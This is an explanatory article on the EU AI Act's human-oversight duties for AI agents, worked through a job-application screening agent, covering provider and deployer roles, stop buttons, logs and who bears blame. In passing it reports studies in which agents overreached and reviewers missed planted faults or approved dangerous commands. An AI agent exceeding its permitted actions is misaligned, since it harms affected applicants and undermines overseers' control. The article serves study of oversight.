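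A compliance officer might do better or worse than these results suggest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. Someone who can't read code at all might do even worse. But the test with a charge and an equal refund requires knowledge of billing rather than Python, and a finance clerk might think of it sooner than a programmer would.

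Feedback may help reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this increase, since the study had no group without feedback. A company could try something similar by adding a few invented violations to the actions its reviewers check each week and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. It would have to count the catches itself rather than rely on how confident reviewers feel, because participants' confidence hardly changed after they saw their results.

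## What the EU AI Act requires of people who oversee an AI system

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require some companies to assign competent, trained people to oversee their AI systems. It will also require the makers of those systems to build them so that such people can oversee them. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. These duties cover an agent that sorts job applications, but almost certainly not the airline's refund agent.

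Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads job applications, scores each one and sends rejections. The personnel manager sets its rules in a console. She chooses the qualifications a job requires, the score below which the agent rejects an applicant, and the cases a recruiter has to see first.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act divides most duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system "under its authority" for anything other than private purposes. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act's term "operator" covers both companies, not the person at the console.

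One company may make the language model for a recruitment agent, another may make the platform for building agents, and a consultancy may put the agent together. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes such value chains as often "far more complex and dynamic" than the Act's roles.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment. The list doesn't include airline refunds or transfers between a bank customer's own accounts, but an agent that judges whether the customer can have a loan would be high-risk.

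Requiring a person's approval doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The recruitment agent therefore stays high-risk even if the manager sends every rejection to a recruiter for approval. The Act does exempt some systems that only do limited preparatory or procedural work, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that systems that profile people can't qualify, and that a company has to document its reasons before relying on the exemption. The exemption could probably cover an agent that only books interview rooms, but not one that scores applicants.

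The provider's description of a product also affects whether it counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover products with many possible uses. If the provider presents such a product as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. A company that sells an agent builder "for every department" could therefore be selling a high-risk system without having thought about recruitment. Banning recruitment uses in its terms of service wouldn't help if its advertisements showed an agent sorting CVs.

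### Later dates and an exception for older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

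Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If the vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that type of agent only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could buy an unchanged version in 2029 and still be exempt. It applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so the employer's own duties would apparently be delayed as well. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

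However, few agents stay unchanged for two years. Vendors often replace the language model an agent runs on, and nobody has yet settled whether this counts as a significant change in design. A vendor that treated every new model as a minor update could postpone its duties indefinitely.

In the meantime, parts of the Act are still relevant to agents. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, and an AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025. The Omnibus weakened the literacy duty, which also covers the airline's refund agent. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

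### What the recruitment console has to offer

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's main design duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The article lists five things that these people must be able to do. It doesn't describe any screens, so the table's right-hand column shows only one way to apply it.

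| What the overseer must be able to do | What the recruitment console could offer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | A list of the file types and languages the agent reads poorly, and a daily count of rejections under each rule |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | The application itself before the agent's score |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 62 means and which rule led to the rejection |
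| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to return a rejected applicant to the pool |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that also holds back rejections not yet sent |

The last row is the most concrete requirement. Article 14 calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a vendor would struggle to argue that its product complied if users had no way to stop a running agent. Four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented way to stop them. Somebody also has to define a safe state for the agent to stop in. If the agent has rejected 200 of 500 applicants when the manager stops it, the other 300 should wait for a recruiter, and the console should show the manager the 200 rejections that have already gone out.

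The duties in the other rows are far more open to interpretation. A vendor could try to meet the duty on over-reliance with a warning in the manual, or it could test its screen on recruiters by planting some wrong rejections and measuring how many they catch. Article 14 requires only that people be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely, which the warning might satisfy. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that.

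Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but not that a person check every rejection. If an agent rejected 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, spending three minutes on each rejection would take 95 hours. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The EU's data protection law separately restricts making important decisions about people without human involvement, so an employer that relied on Article 14 alone to justify automatic rejections could still break that law.

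A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the vendor could instruct employers to have a recruiter read every application that scores between 55 and 65, rather than build a check on those scores into the system. The measures must be in proportion to the risks and to how independently the agent acts, but Article 14 gives no way to calculate whether they are enough.

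It is also unclear who is responsible for a dashboard that the employer buys separately. If the agent's vendor builds another company's dashboard into the agent, the two companies have to agree in writing on the information and help the vendor needs to comply. If the employer instead adds a product such as Agent 365, the vendor still has to make the agent possible to oversee, but the dashboard's seller doesn't clearly have a matching duty.

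### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as the deployer, to use the agent according to the vendor's instructions, monitor it, and assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The Act doesn't prescribe a course, certificate or number of hours of training. For this agent, the manager would at least need to know what the scores measure, which kinds of application the agent handles badly, how her rules interact, and how to stop the agent. She'd also need practice spotting wrong rejections, because an explanation of over-reliance doesn't give her that experience. The weakened literacy duty doesn't lower this requirement, so an employer can't defend leaving the overseer of a high-risk system untrained by pointing out that the law guarantees no particular level of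 literacy.

Authority may be harder to arrange than training. A manager who can see that the agent is rejecting good candidates, but has to ask the IT department to stop it, hardly has the authority the article requires. GitLab separates viewing agents' activity from changing their rules, and a similar setup in recruitment would create this problem. Support presumably includes time, and an employer that gave one person 11 hours of alerts to review each day would not be providing enough of it for real oversight.

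An employer that controls the system's logs must also keep them for at least six months. Traces like UiPath's, which are kept for 90 days by default, would not meet this requirement unless the employer extended the period or kept copies. Six months may be too short if a rejected applicant later claims discrimination, and Article 26 requires a longer period if the system's purpose warrants one.

The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Suppose the manager discovers that the agent, used exactly as instructed, marks down applicants who took parental leave. If the employer has reason to think this endangers applicants' fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and promptly inform the vendor and the national authority, not just adjust a rule and keep using the agent.

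A common misconception among deployers about these duties is "That is the vendor's job", according to a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act, writing in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. This is one adviser's experience, and the article gives the old application date. But the mistake is easy to make when a product's console already offers rules, logs and a stop button, because an employer can have all three without assigning anyone to use them.

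### When a new rule makes the employer a provider

Changing the rules can affect who is responsible for the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

Under the Act, a change to an AI system is a substantial modification only if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system still meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change that the provider planned for in that assessment is therefore not a substantial modification, however much it affects applicants.

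| What the personnel manager changes | Had the vendor planned for it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| She raises the minimum score from 60 to 65, within a range the vendor assessed | Yes | The employer remains a deployer |
| She switches off the recruiter's review, although the vendor's instructions require it | Presumably not | The employer breaches Article 26 and may also have made a substantial modification |
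| She writes "Prefer applicants without gaps in their careers" | Unclear | Guidance or a court has to decide |
| She uses the agent to choose which current employees to dismiss | No, if the vendor sold it only for recruitment | The employer very probably becomes the provider |

The career-gap rule is the most typical of a no-code console. The vendor planned for customers to write rules in the box, but it can't have assessed every sentence they might type. This rule would disadvantage parents and people who have been ill, and it could undo the vendor's work on bias. The vendor would argue that it never foresaw such a rule, and the employer would reply that it used the product as sold. Both positions are reasonable, and the definition doesn't settle which is correct.

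Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, says substantial modification is generally not an option for ready-made tools with a specific function. That should reassure an employer that buys a recruitment tool with a few sliders, but it is less reassuring for a console that accepts free text, because the customer can change much more. A vendor could reduce the doubt by listing the settings and ranges it has assessed and having the console warn the manager before she saves a rule outside them.

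An employer can also become a provider without using a recruitment product. Suppose the manager has a general office agent whose vendor clearly excludes recruitment from its permitted uses. She uploads CVs and tells the agent to choose the best ten for each vacancy. If she makes this the agent's regular job, she changes its purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 makes her employer the provider. She could do this in an afternoon without asking a lawyer or an engineer, and the console might not show anything unusual.

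If the vendor hasn't excluded recruitment, it is less clear who the provider is. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the general agent might already be high-risk. In that case, the manager wouldn't have turned it into a high-risk system, and the vendor would be a provider from the start. Yet Data Protection Report treats an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs as a provider. The two companies might both be providers, the vendor of the platform and the manager's company of the agent built on it, but neither source settles this.

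An employer that counts as a provider would take on serious duties, even if it only meant to save its recruiters some time. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces part of the list, which includes putting the system through a conformity assessment, drawing up a formal declaration, affixing the CE mark and registering the system. The employer would also take on the design duty in Article 14, for software it didn't write.

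The original vendor then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it usually has to help. Since the Omnibus, it must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, and it can be fined for refusing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system doesn't have to help. The manager with the folder of CVs would therefore leave her employer with a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's documents.

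### Questions left to guidance and the courts

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the Omnibus also calls for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. These could clarify whether a customer's prose rule can be a substantial modification and how much of the oversight a vendor may leave to the employer. The classification guidelines are further along, with a final version expected by the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft high-risk guidelines*, 2026). None of these guidelines are binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

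Technical standards could help vendors more directly, for instance by specifying how to test an override control. The Omnibus calls for guidance and standards well before the new dates, but the dates don't depend on them. A vendor designing its console today has to choose its tests without knowing which ones a regulator will accept.

Vendors and employers may also answer to different authorities. If the same company makes both the language model and the recruitment agent, the Commission's AI Office supervises it, while a national authority supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the vendor can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and a recruitment round could easily be over by then.

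### Whether the overseer takes the blame

Critics worry that oversight duties give companies somebody to blame. Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly rejects hundreds of people. The vendor can point to the trained overseer the law required, and the employer can point to the manager named on the form, even though she may have had no realistic chance of finding the fault. In February 2026, administrators at companies using Copilot could see the correct rule switched on while Microsoft's software failed to apply it. A personnel manager in that position would look negligent to anyone who saw only the console and the result.

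In tests by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues, many people approved dangerous commands or missed hidden faults, which supports part of this worry. Still, oversight partly works. People in Yan's experiment stopped much of the overreach, and better prompts helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refuse more unsafe requests. How well oversight works depends heavily on what the screen shows. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, therefore goes too far in objecting that the Act relies on oversight "when there is no evidence that it actually works".

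This gives some force to the usual defence of the Act, that Article 14 makes the vendor, as provider, responsible for designing that screen. The vendor must make faults noticeable and decisions reversible, and the employer must supply the training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the manager personally. If the vendor's software ignores a rule that she set correctly, the Act gives a regulator grounds to pursue the vendor and does not make her responsible for a fault she couldn't see.

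The defence has gaps, though. The vendor can use its instructions to assign part of the oversight to the employer, and if those instructions list many checks, it would be easy to find one that the manager skipped. The Act also doesn't govern how an employer treats its own staff, so the employer could pay a fine and still dismiss her. And if one of her rules counts as a substantial modification, the design duty moves from the vendor to her employer. People who set rules in consoles are the most likely to make such a modification, usually without knowing it.

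A manager who accepts the oversight role can partly protect herself by asking for written authority to stop the agent without anyone's permission, and for a list of the settings the vendor assessed. She can also ask that the logs record what the console showed her as well as what the agent did. Without that record, an investigator who already knows about the fault may find it hard to believe that she couldn't have seen it.
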